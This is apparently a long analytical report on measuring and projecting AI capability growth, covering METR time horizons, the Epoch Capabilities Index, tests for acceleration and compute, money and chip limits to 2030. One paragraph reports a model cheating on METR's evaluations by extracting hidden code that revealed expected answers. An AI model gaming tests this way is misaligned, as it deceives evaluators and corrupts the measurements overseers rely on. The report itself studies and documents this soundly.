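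The doubling time is more sensitive to errors that affect only short or only long tasks. Kwa and colleagues found a clear case when they applied METR's method to SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of real software bugs that comes with time estimates. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, which came out less than ten months later, the horizon grew about sixfold on METR's own tasks but more than sixtyfold on SWE-bench Verified. Much of the difference probably comes from time estimates that are too low for the easy bugs. When METR had people fix four bugs estimated to take under 15 minutes, they took 33 minutes on average. If easy tasks take longer than estimated, the measured horizons of weak models are too short and growth looks too fast.

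### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI's method doesn't need human times. It adapts item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who took different exams. The basic formula is:

chance of success = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's capability and b is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* compares this shared scale to chess, where both players and puzzles can have ratings. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope a controls how quickly scores rise with capability.

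To see how this connects models that have no useful test in common, suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test and almost nothing on a hard one, while a new model scores almost 100% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. These scores show that the new model is better, but not by how much. Now add a model from the years between that scores 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 1, this model is 2 units above the easy test, because σ(2) is 0.88, and 2 units below the hard test, because σ(−2) is 0.12. The hard test is therefore 4 units harder than the easy one. Since the old model is level with the easy test and the new model is level with the hard one, the new model is 4 units more capable.

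Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, estimating all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. They left out models with three scores or fewer. The formula contains no dates, yet the capabilities of the leading models rose in roughly a straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so one unit is about the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5. At 0.55 units a year, that improvement should take 23 months. It took OpenAI 29, probably because GPT-4 was well ahead of the trend when it came out. The scale also correlates fairly well with METR's horizons (R² = 0.85). One unit corresponds to a horizon about 40 times as long, so at 0.55 units a year the horizon doubles about every four months. This is faster than METR's seven-month trend, perhaps because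 most of the models with enough scores are recent.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same approach with new data and a different scale. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, it now adds Bayesian modeling, which includes uncertainty in the results. Judging by the models that fix the scale, one of Ho and colleagues' units equals about 24 ECI points.

For a retrospective analysis, Epoch AI relaxed its rules to include older models with fewer test results. The best score rose from 109 for Google's GLaM in December 2021 to 142 for o1 in December 2024 and 154 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The uncertainty interval is 89 to 116 for GLaM but only 140 to 144 for o1. The gain from GLaM to o1 could therefore be much larger or somewhat smaller than 33 points, almost entirely because GLaM's score is so uncertain.

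The index is even less useful for 2020 and most of 2021. Epoch AI found only two usable points from 2019 and 2020 and left those years out. No ECI figure therefore covers the full period from 2020 to 2025, and anyone who quotes one has extrapolated the trend backwards across GPT-3's release.

A shortage of high scores also makes the top of the scale uncertain. When every model does badly on a new benchmark, it is difficult to tell whether the test is very hard or impossible. Ho and colleagues think this has probably led them to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

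### Leaked questions and missing skills

Another problem with old benchmarks is that once their questions and answers are on the internet, they can end up in the text developers use to train new models. GPT-3 came out a few months before MMLU, so it can't have trained on the published test, but every model since then could have. Such leaks raise the scores of later models more than those of earlier ones, which would exaggerate progress.

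METR's results are better protected from leaks because it keeps most of its tasks private. In the revised set, solutions are public for 1 of 66 SWAA tasks, 28 of 157 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks. When METR left out the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by only 5% to 10%, but that of Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, fell by 40%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR suspects that the model is just very good at the optimization problems in RE-Bench. Leaks therefore probably explain little of the growth in time horizons up to 2025. The ECI draws on many more public tests, including MMLU, so leaks are more likely to have inflated it.

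Both measures also lean towards coding and mathematics, or at least towards problems whose answers a computer can check, which limits how much they confirm each other. If AI had improved quickly at code and slowly at everything else, the time horizon and the ECI would still have risen together.

There is some evidence of fast progress on other kinds of task too. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at tasks including self-driving and using a computer, and found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. Much of the data was less reliable than METR's own data. For some tasks, how long the task takes people is also a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* points out that AI fails at some simple spatial puzzles that people solve very quickly.

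Kwa and colleagues also tested whether AI did worse on messy tasks. They scored tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as needing real-time coordination or having to ration something irreplaceable. Each extra point lowered success rates by about 8 percentage points, after accounting for task length. However, on tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and tidier halves. This suggests that the measured pace of progress also holds for messier tasks, but even the messier half was fairly tidy. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

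The ECI also relies on the assumption that one number can describe a model. This often works well, but Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on coding than their overall capability predicted and worse on a test that used images. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialized model may get a low score even if it is very capable in its field. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* instead estimates four abilities for each model, partly because some tests are trivial for people but hard for AI.

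A broader measure exists for only part of the period. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* describes a framework that covers ten areas of human cognition, on which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5's generation of models did well at reading, writing and mathematics but poorly at storing long-term memories. Two scores can't establish a trend, but they suggest a large improvement on a test that wasn't mostly about code.

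### The baseline

Progress from 2025 to 2030 has to beat these figures. The end point is January 1, 2025, except where the table gives another date.

| Measure | Start | End | Progress | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR 50% time horizon | 2 seconds (GPT-2) | 39 minutes (o1) | About 10 doublings, or 9 by the fitted line | High that it grew more than a hundredfold; moderate for the number of doublings, because of how METR timed the shortest tasks |
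| SWAA success rate | 40% (GPT-2) | 100% (o1) | 60 points | Good up to GPT-4, useless afterwards |
| HCAST success rate | 0% (GPT-3) | 54% (o1) | 54 points | Good from 2023; too hard to show earlier progress |
| RE-Bench success rate | 0% (GPT-3) | 11% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version) | 11 points | Low, with only seven tasks |
| "Rosetta Stone" scale | 1.60 (GPT-4, March 2023) | 2.65 (GPT-5, August 2025) | 0.55 units a year by the fitted line (0.45–0.67) | Moderate for recent years; low if extended back to 2020 |
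| Epoch Capabilities Index | 109 (GLaM, December 2021) | 142 (o1) | 33 points in three years | Good for 2024, low for 2021 and 2022; no figure for 2020 |

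## Testing whether progress has already sped up

An average for 2020–2025 can hide a change of pace within that period. If AI progress sped up in 2024, merely continuing at the new pace would produce more improvement in 2025–2030 than in 2020–2025. Progress on coding and mathematics tests did speed up around 2024. It is much less clear whether progress sped up in other kinds of work, or whether the faster pace will last.

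### Noise, jumps and convenient start dates

A few data points give a poor estimate of a slope. METR's confidence intervals often run from about half a model's time horizon to about double it, which corresponds to a standard error of about half a doubling. If the errors are independent, the true doubling time is seven months, and five models come out at even intervals over one year, the fitted doubling time could easily be anywhere from four months to two years. With nine models over two years, the range is five to ten months. The real ranges are probably somewhat narrower, because all the models attempt the same tasks and the errors they share cancel out.

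In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that the time horizon of AI models had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. These figures suggest a steady acceleration, though only four models had set new records in 2025 by then. The estimate also depends on which tasks are used. Between two of those models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February and GPT-5 in August, the doubling time was 126 days on METR's original tasks but 89 days on the tasks METR adopted in January 2026. Greenblatt concluded only that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before. The very fast progress he had thought possible would have meant a horizon of about eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was 2.3 hours.

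A one-time jump can also look like a steeper slope. Suppose an index rises 10 points a year, but one model in the middle of a two-year stretch adds an extra 10 points at once. The index gains 30 points in two years, or 15 a year, although it rose by 10 a year both before and after the jump. Telling the two apart requires several models on each side of the jump, enough to measure both slopes.

Noise makes some stretches of any series steeper than others, so anyone who tries enough start dates will find an apparent acceleration. A safer test is to fit a curve to the early data and check how well it predicts the later data. If the acceleration was only noise, a curve that bends upward to follow it will overshoot the later data.

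### Epoch AI's test

Epoch AI ran a test of this kind in April 2026 on four measures of capability. Two were the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The third was an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks. The fourth used WeirdML V2, which tests how well models write code for unusual machine learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure:

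| Curve | Formula | Pace over time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Can jump and change slope when reasoning models arrive |
| Piecewise line | A line with at most one bend | Changes once, or not at all |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
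| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Rises exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Goes to infinity at t₀ |

For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and used them to predict the scores of later models. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and predicted again, repeating this to the end of the data. It scored each curve mainly by its average error over the six months after each cutoff. Epoch AI chose this window beforehand as a compromise, because a shorter one would hardly test a forecast and a longer one would leave too little data.

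Epoch AI also had to allow for how often companies release models. If the best model changes twice a year instead of every month, the record falls months behind what developers can currently build, so more frequent releases can look like faster progress. To check this, Epoch AI repeated the analysis on the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and on daily values that rise in a straight line from one record to the next. The overall conclusions stayed the same. It also dropped individual models to see whether a different curve would fit best.

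Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023: the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Separating reasoning models from other models predicted these three best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast.

However, several of the curves with a gradually rising pace did nearly as well on each measure. The data therefore can't show whether AI sped up once or is still speeding up. The two possibilities imply almost the same progress over a few months, but very different levels of progress by 2030.

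Epoch AI also had the benefit of hindsight when it split out reasoning models in 2026. A forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to draw a separate line for them. "Reasoning" is a loose label for several changes that came within a few months of each other. Developers began using more reinforcement learning and more inference compute, and models began writing out long chains of reasoning. The study can't separate the effects of these changes.

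In its earlier analysis of the ECI alone, Epoch AI dated the speed-up to April 2024. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before then and about 15 afterwards. But the first reasoning model came out only in September 2024. Either the estimated date is a few months early, which could easily happen with so few models, or something else was already speeding up progress. The slopes may also shift a little, because Epoch AI has since changed how it calculates the index, a change that its *Our latest work* dates to November 4, 2026.

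On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted the scores best. Epoch AI gives two possible reasons. The first is that the test allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such unusually tight restrictions. The second is that Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. If the first reason is right, progress sped up only where developers trained for it, but if the second is right, the WeirdML V2 results are very weak evidence either way.

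Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not be general, because the three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, fields that companies have deliberately targeted and that suit reinforcement learning best. Some later evidence supports this warning. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November 2026 update, models were still weaker at judgment than at coding. Naam finds that the length of real tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implies.

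### METR's shrinking doubling time

METR's doubling time for the time horizon has fallen from about seven months to 4.3 and then to 3.6. It would be natural to read this as AI speeding up twice, but METR changed its tasks each time and also counted different models. In January 2026, METR published its estimates for the old and new tasks side by side. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals where METR reported them:

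| Models released since | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 4.3-month figure is the 131 days in the middle row. On the original tasks, the interval for models since 2023 includes the long-run figure of 196 days, so those models alone are weak evidence of a change. The evidence looks much stronger on the revised tasks, where the interval excludes 196 days, even though both columns describe largely the same models.

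METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. This lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR also switched to different testing software, but this had a relatively small effect. METR thinks the new tasks are better overall but probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The top row didn't change because METR could not retest the oldest models and reused their old results.

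The bottom row probably exaggerates the speed-up. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. GPT-4o had a horizon of between 5 and 9 minutes in May 2024, depending on the tasks and software, and o1 had one of 39 minutes that December. A trend that begins in 2024 therefore starts with a period in which the horizon could grow quickly without AI improving much. This can't fully explain the speed-up, because the horizon kept growing quickly after it passed 30 minutes.

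The older data also suggest that the acceleration is real. From GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-4 in March 2023, the horizon doubled about every seven months, whichever set of tasks is used for GPT-4. METR's way of timing very short tasks may have made GPT-2's horizon look too short. If it was 12 seconds instead of 2, the doubling time before GPT-4 would be ten to twelve months, and the later speed-up would be larger.

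In November 2026 METR introduced a harder set of tasks. According to Newsroom America, it includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. On the new tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

That is about 110 days, which falls between METR's January figures for models since 2023 and models since 2024, so it doesn't show that AI progress sped up again during 2026. Comparing 27 hours with the 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 a year earlier gives a longer doubling time of about five months. This doesn't show that progress slowed down, because the two horizons come from different tasks and METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is wide.

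The results for individual models in 2026 were very noisy. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in April that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

Cheating also makes progress harder to measure. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. In its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. On one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored these attempts. If newer models cheat more, the measured trend depends partly on how well METR detects the cheating.

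### The case for a plateau

In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that the recent growth could be a step on the way to a plateau. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* treats a model's time horizon, h, as the product of two abilities:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

Here b is the base ability that a model gets from pretraining and other ordinary training, and r is the ability it gets from learning to reason. For models without reasoning, r is zero. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution. Both abilities follow S-curves over time. They grow slowly at first, speed up until they reach half their maximum at an inflection point, and then level off.

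Multiplying two S-curves can produce something that looks exponential. Suppose base ability grows eightfold and levels off, and reasoning then multiplies the result by another eight before it levels off too. The total grows 64-fold, or six doublings. Anyone who tracked only the total might expect a seventh, even though neither source of growth has any left to give.

The researchers fitted this formula to the 15 record-setting models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025. Base ability reached its inflection point in November 2024, and they projected that reasoning would reach its own in June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026. After that it levels off, unless someone finds another breakthrough as large as reasoning. They didn't claim to have shown that a plateau was coming, and they called continued exponential growth plausible.

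We can estimate where the plateau would be. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2.9 hours, and one more doubling by June 2026 would make it about six. Both factors in the formula would then be at half their maximum or more, so the horizon could at most quadruple, to 24 hours. Base ability would probably be close to its maximum already, so a plateau of 12 to 15 hours is more likely.

METR measured a horizon of 12 hours the month the paper came out, and 27 hours by November. The change of tasks might explain some of the excess over the fitted curves, but probably not a factor of two. The curves therefore look too low, although METR's wide intervals make this somewhat uncertain.

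The researchers also fitted a single S-curve to the horizon as a whole, and it did worse. Its inflection point was in June 2025, when the best horizon was about 1.6 hours, so the curve should level off a little above three hours. In December 2025, two months before the paper, METR had published a horizon of 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5.

This curve had by far the lowest error on the data they used. But they measured errors in the horizon itself rather than in its logarithm, so the newest models almost entirely determined the result. A 10% error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is 17 minutes, about three times GPT-4's horizon. They acknowledge that METR's curve minimizes a different kind of error, that their formula has more adjustable parameters, and that they tested it only on data they had used to fit it.

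METR gives a more basic reason to distrust such forecasts. The left half of an S-curve looks exponential, so before growth slows, tiny changes in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. This makes a plateau hard to predict from the curve alone, and it means that smooth exponential growth so far can't rule one out.

Separating base ability from reasoning still makes sense, and there is now better evidence on each. Pretraining loss roughly measures what a model learned before reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. So for a while, OpenAI's models improved a great deal with almost no change in the base, as the researchers had supposed.

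Developers can't repeat all of the growth in reinforcement learning compute, because it already makes up more than half of training compute and can no longer grow much faster than the total. That is a good reason to expect gains from reinforcement learning to slow, though nobody can tell from a chart when that will happen.

But base ability did improve. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed figures OpenAI had published for 13 models, all tested on the same text from the company's own code. Log-perplexity, a standard way of expressing the loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Because the text was code, the change might be smaller for other kinds of writing.

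The steep fall may be a one-time catch-up. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment thread, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Solving old problems and then using the computing power that had built up in the meantime could produce a steep fall for a few months. gw treats this as the default explanation, though not an established one. If it is correct, base ability at OpenAI had stalled for fixable reasons and had not reached a ceiling.

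The faster fall in loss also hasn't produced an equally clear break in overall capability. Techkoll's Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index, the MCI, shows one. METR tentatively explains this by differences in how much models benefit from writing longer answers. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, notes that loss also leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning. A sharp improvement in the base model can therefore add little to overall capability for a time if gains from reasoning slow down, or if developers haven't yet trained the new model to make full use of that improvement.

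### One release above the trend

Claude Opus 4.6 came less than three months after Opus 4.5. Two months later, in the spring of 2026, came Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities. Many people felt AI was speeding up again, but Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought it was too early to tell.

On Anthropic's version of the ECI, Mythos seemed to represent six months of progress in two, well ahead of the company's past trend. Outside estimates of its score on Epoch AI's version put it about on trend. These estimates were converted from Anthropic's numbers, so they aren't independent evidence, but they do allow a comparison with other companies' models. By that comparison, the field as a whole was roughly where one would have expected.

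Todd considered four explanations. First, Mythos could be a fluke, or a sign that Anthropic was catching up after lagging on the index. Second, Anthropic could have used an unusually large amount of training compute, which would bring later progress forward but could not continue at the same rate. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times larger. Third, AI could have learned general skills, such as planning and correcting its own errors, that would help it with tasks of any length. Fourth, AI might have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were progressing three times as fast.

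Each explanation implies something different about later models. If the result was a fluke, scores should return to the old trend. If it came from one unusually large training run, scores should rise more slowly until the old trend catches up. If AI has learned general skills, time horizons should keep growing faster even if scores on other tests don't. If AI is speeding up research, progress should speed up on most measures and stay faster. Todd favored the first two explanations, partly because he estimated that AI was adding only about 20% to the overall pace of progress.

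He also named five things to watch over the following three months, before he knew how they would turn out:

- Mythos's time horizon at an 80% success rate
- whether the next one or two major models also beat the ECI trend
- whether Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its faster rate
- better estimates of how much AI helps researchers
- whether the price of renting computing power kept rising

Naming these in advance made it harder to pick whichever evidence later looked most exciting. For the first, Todd wrote that the usual relationship between Anthropic's index and METR's results implied a horizon of about six hours at 80% success and 40 hours at 50%.

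METR's results gave less support for an acceleration. Globaia puts the 50% horizon at roughly 17 hours, just past the point where METR considered its tasks reliable. The previous record, set two months earlier, was 12 hours, so the increase is consistent with a doubling time of four months. According to 80,000 Hours, even the best models of September could handle only tasks of about three hours at 80% success, half the length that Todd's calculation had implied for Mythos.

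The combined revenue of AI companies can accelerate even if no company's growth rate rises, because the faster-growing companies make up more of the total each year. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Two companies growing at constant rates could produce a similar pattern. Suppose one starts with 90% of revenue and triples it every year, while the other starts with 10% and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third.

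Something similar may have happened with capability. In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separated the ECI trend by company in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Scores for Anthropic's models also began rising about twice as fast, but not until late 2025. Each company sped up once, at a different time, so the two doublings did not compound into a fourfold speedup at the frontier. On this reading, Anthropic's acceleration could simply be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, which it adopted later than OpenAI.

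A one-time jump at Mythos still fits the newer data poorly, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), which replots the scores METR published when it assessed how fast Anthropic was progressing. A jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits quite well, but dprkay chose that curve after seeing a handful of points, several of them from unnamed models. It would need to predict the scores of Anthropic's next few releases before it deserved as much confidence as Epoch AI's finding about 2024.

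## Projecting compute, money and training methods to 2030

Charts of past results can't show how long the faster pace will last, which depends largely on whether developers can keep multiplying the compute and money behind each model and whether they keep finding better ways to train. Developers face several limits, but most take effect near 2030 or later.

### Where the growth in compute comes from

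Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The cost of a training run has grown 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, so companies got most of their extra compute by spending more.

Part of that cost comes from longer training runs, which tie up the same chips for more time. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI separately estimates that the hardware for the largest clusters has cost 1.9 times as much each year. Another analysis by Epoch AI finds that training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. This allows a three-way split:

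| Source of growth | Per year | Over five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending on hardware for the largest clusters | 1.9x | 25x |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49x | 7x |
| Length of training runs | 1.4x | 5x |
| All three together | 4.0x | about 980x |

The rates come from different datasets and years, so the total is only approximate. Epoch AI found similar results when it broke the growth down by physical quantities, using models from 2018 onwards. The number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, training time 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about 40% of the growth came from using more chips, 33% from longer runs and 27% from faster chips.

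Chip performance is the only one of these factors that improves without a developer spending more or waiting longer. That improvement alone would multiply training compute by about seven in five years.

### Comparing the two periods

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3×10^23 operations. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 3×10^26 to train Grok 3, which it released in February 2025. That is a thousandfold increase in under five years, or a little over fourfold a year, close to the 4.4-fold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates for the period since 2010.

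Training compute grew in bursts. GPT-4 used about ten times as much compute as any model before it, and for nearly two years afterwards almost every leading model used a similar amount or less. Epoch AI gives several reasons for such pauses. Algorithms keep improving, so a company that waits gets more from the same compute. Each tenfold increase also takes new engineering, and buying the chips for a training run can cost ten times as much as using them for that run. A year or two without a much larger model is therefore weak evidence that growth has ended.

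For the later period, Epoch AI projects another thousandfold increase in training compute, to about 10^29 operations by 2030. The largest AI cluster of 2020 would need more than 3,000 years to perform that many. The thousandfold figure doesn't quite match the projected total, which is only about 330 times Grok 3's compute and about 200 times that of Grok 4, a mid-2025 model that Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run.

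Either way, this projection has training compute growing no faster in 2025–2030 than in 2020–2025. Anyone who expects AI to improve faster than before needs another reason, such as better algorithms, more effective use of the same compute, or AI's help with research.

### Nesov's case for a slowdown

Vladimir Nesov's argument in *Slowdown After 2028* begins with what successive training systems cost:

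| Year | Training system | Cost | Compute for one model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips | not given | 2×10^25 |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | $4–5 billion | 3×10^26 |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | $22–28 billion | 4×10^27 |
| 2028, if the trend holds | not given | $140 billion | 5×10^28 |
| 2030, if the trend holds | not given | $770 billion | not given |

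From 2022 to 2026, the speed of these systems rises about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year. Nesov thinks a company could just about afford the 2028 system but not the 2030 one, unless AI was already a huge commercial success.

If spending stops rising, compute can grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, which Nesov estimates will rise 1.4-fold a year. The systems of 2028 would be about 2,000 times as fast as those of 2022. Repeating that increase at 1.4-fold a year would take about 22.6 years (ln 2000 / ln 1.4), which is how he arrives at 2050.

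One reader replied that this was too pessimistic. He expected chip production to grow 1.3-fold a year and chips to improve 1.2-fold, for a combined 1.56-fold a year. At that rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years instead of 22.6. Chipmakers could also cut their very high profit margins, but Nesov calculated that this would save only about 2.8 years, and only once.

These replies change the slowdown's projected length more than its projected start date. AI progress would also slow later than compute growth. Another reader guessed that even a complete freeze on compute and hiring would take two or three years to halve the rate of algorithmic progress.

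### When each limit takes effect

Money isn't the only thing that could run short. These are the main limits that Nesov, Epoch AI and 80,000 Hours describe:

| Limit | When it takes effect | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public text | Between 2026 and 2030 | Developers reuse text or turn to video and AI-generated data |
| Length of training runs | About May 2027, or anywhere from August 2025 to September 2029 | About a third of past growth disappears |
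| Investors' money | 2027 to 2029, unless AI earns enough to pay for itself | Compute grows about 1.4-fold a year |
| Electricity | 2028 to 2030 | Companies must build many more power plants |
| Chipmaking machines | From 2029 | Total AI compute grows about 1.5-fold a year |
| Construction times | Gradually, as projects get larger | A trillion-dollar cluster arrives around 2035 instead of 2030 |
| Supply of researchers | Early 2030s | Algorithms improve more slowly |

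The useful length of a training run is limited because a company that starts too early is left using old methods and chips. Suppose a company trains a model for L years before a fixed release date. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, or about 4.05-fold together, so starting L years before release makes each hour of training 4.05^L times less useful. The total benefit is proportional to L/4.05^L, which is highest when L = 1/ln 4.05, or 0.715 years (8.6 months).

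Training runs may stop getting longer well before that. *AI in 2030* mentions reports that they have settled at about two months, which would put much more pressure on the supply of chips. By Epoch AI's figures, the largest runs use about 2.5% of the world's leading AI chips while they last, and total capacity grows 2.3-fold a year. A run with a thousand times as much compute would use about 7% of the world's capacity in 2030 if runs keep getting 1.4 times longer each year, and about 39% if their length stays the same.

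The second figure looks very hard to achieve. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including what it used for research and serving customers. The five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Their compute can grow faster than the world's total for a while if they take a larger share, but as a group they can gain little more than one doubling that way.

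Construction causes a more gradual slowdown. A company can rent a few hundred chips almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A very large data center takes one to three years, and a new leading-edge chip factory takes four or five. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that investors would want to see what one expansion earned before they paid for the next, so longer projects would mean longer waits. Its best guess was that every tenfold increase in a company's compute would add about a year to the wait. OpenAI then had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but the delays would push that to about 2035.

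Even then, companies could keep training runs growing fivefold a year for another year or two by giving those runs a larger share of their compute. Companies also build some data centers much faster than usual. For example, xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days.

The largest data centers don't show the predicted slowdown yet. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or more than threefold a year. The next doubling may be slower. The largest known site has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, and Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Unless another site gets there first, that doubling will take at least 11 months.

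Chipmaking could become the tightest limit near the end of the decade. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips. After AI chip production doubles once more, further growth would depend on new factories, which need lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. 80,000 Hours thinks ASML might be able to support only 20% annual growth in chip production from 2029. With chips improving 30% a year, total compute would grow by just over 50% a year.

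At current levels of chip sales, AI would use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, and another tenfold increase would take it to 40%. But electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times as much for it, which would make it easier to get.

### What the companies can pay

So far, Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Both companies' spending has grown faster than the 2.2-fold rate that the forecast of longer construction times started from.

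The largest technology companies are paying for much of the construction. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, and *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, 2026) reports that they plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) adds up future commitments by those four and Oracle. The commitments include leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items, so the total doesn't show how much AI compute the companies will buy before 2030.

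The five companies can't keep raising their spending out of existing income. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that their capital spending was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Money for further increases has to come from borrowing, outside investors or new AI revenue.

80,000 Hours puts the annualized revenue of frontier AI companies at around $100 billion in September 2026, after 5.5-fold growth so far that year. If revenue then doubled every year, it would reach $1.6 trillion in the autumn of 2030. Nesov's $770 billion training system would cost nearly half of that, which is far too much for a single company that also has to serve customers. If revenue tripled every year, it would reach $8.1 trillion, and the same system would cost less than a tenth of it.

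Growth this fast often slows as companies get larger. After Anthropic's revenue first reached an annual rate of $1 billion, it grew about tenfold per year, but Epoch AI found that growth since July 2025 had been closer to sevenfold per year. Companies also have to cover the cost of answering customers' questions before they can spend revenue on training.

That second use of compute is growing quickly too. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world can serve grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects developers to keep splitting compute fairly evenly between training and use, because a better-trained model needs less computation to give an equally good answer. But a company that can't meet demand may prefer to use more of its compute to serve customers and less for training.

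### Nesov's estimates from 2026

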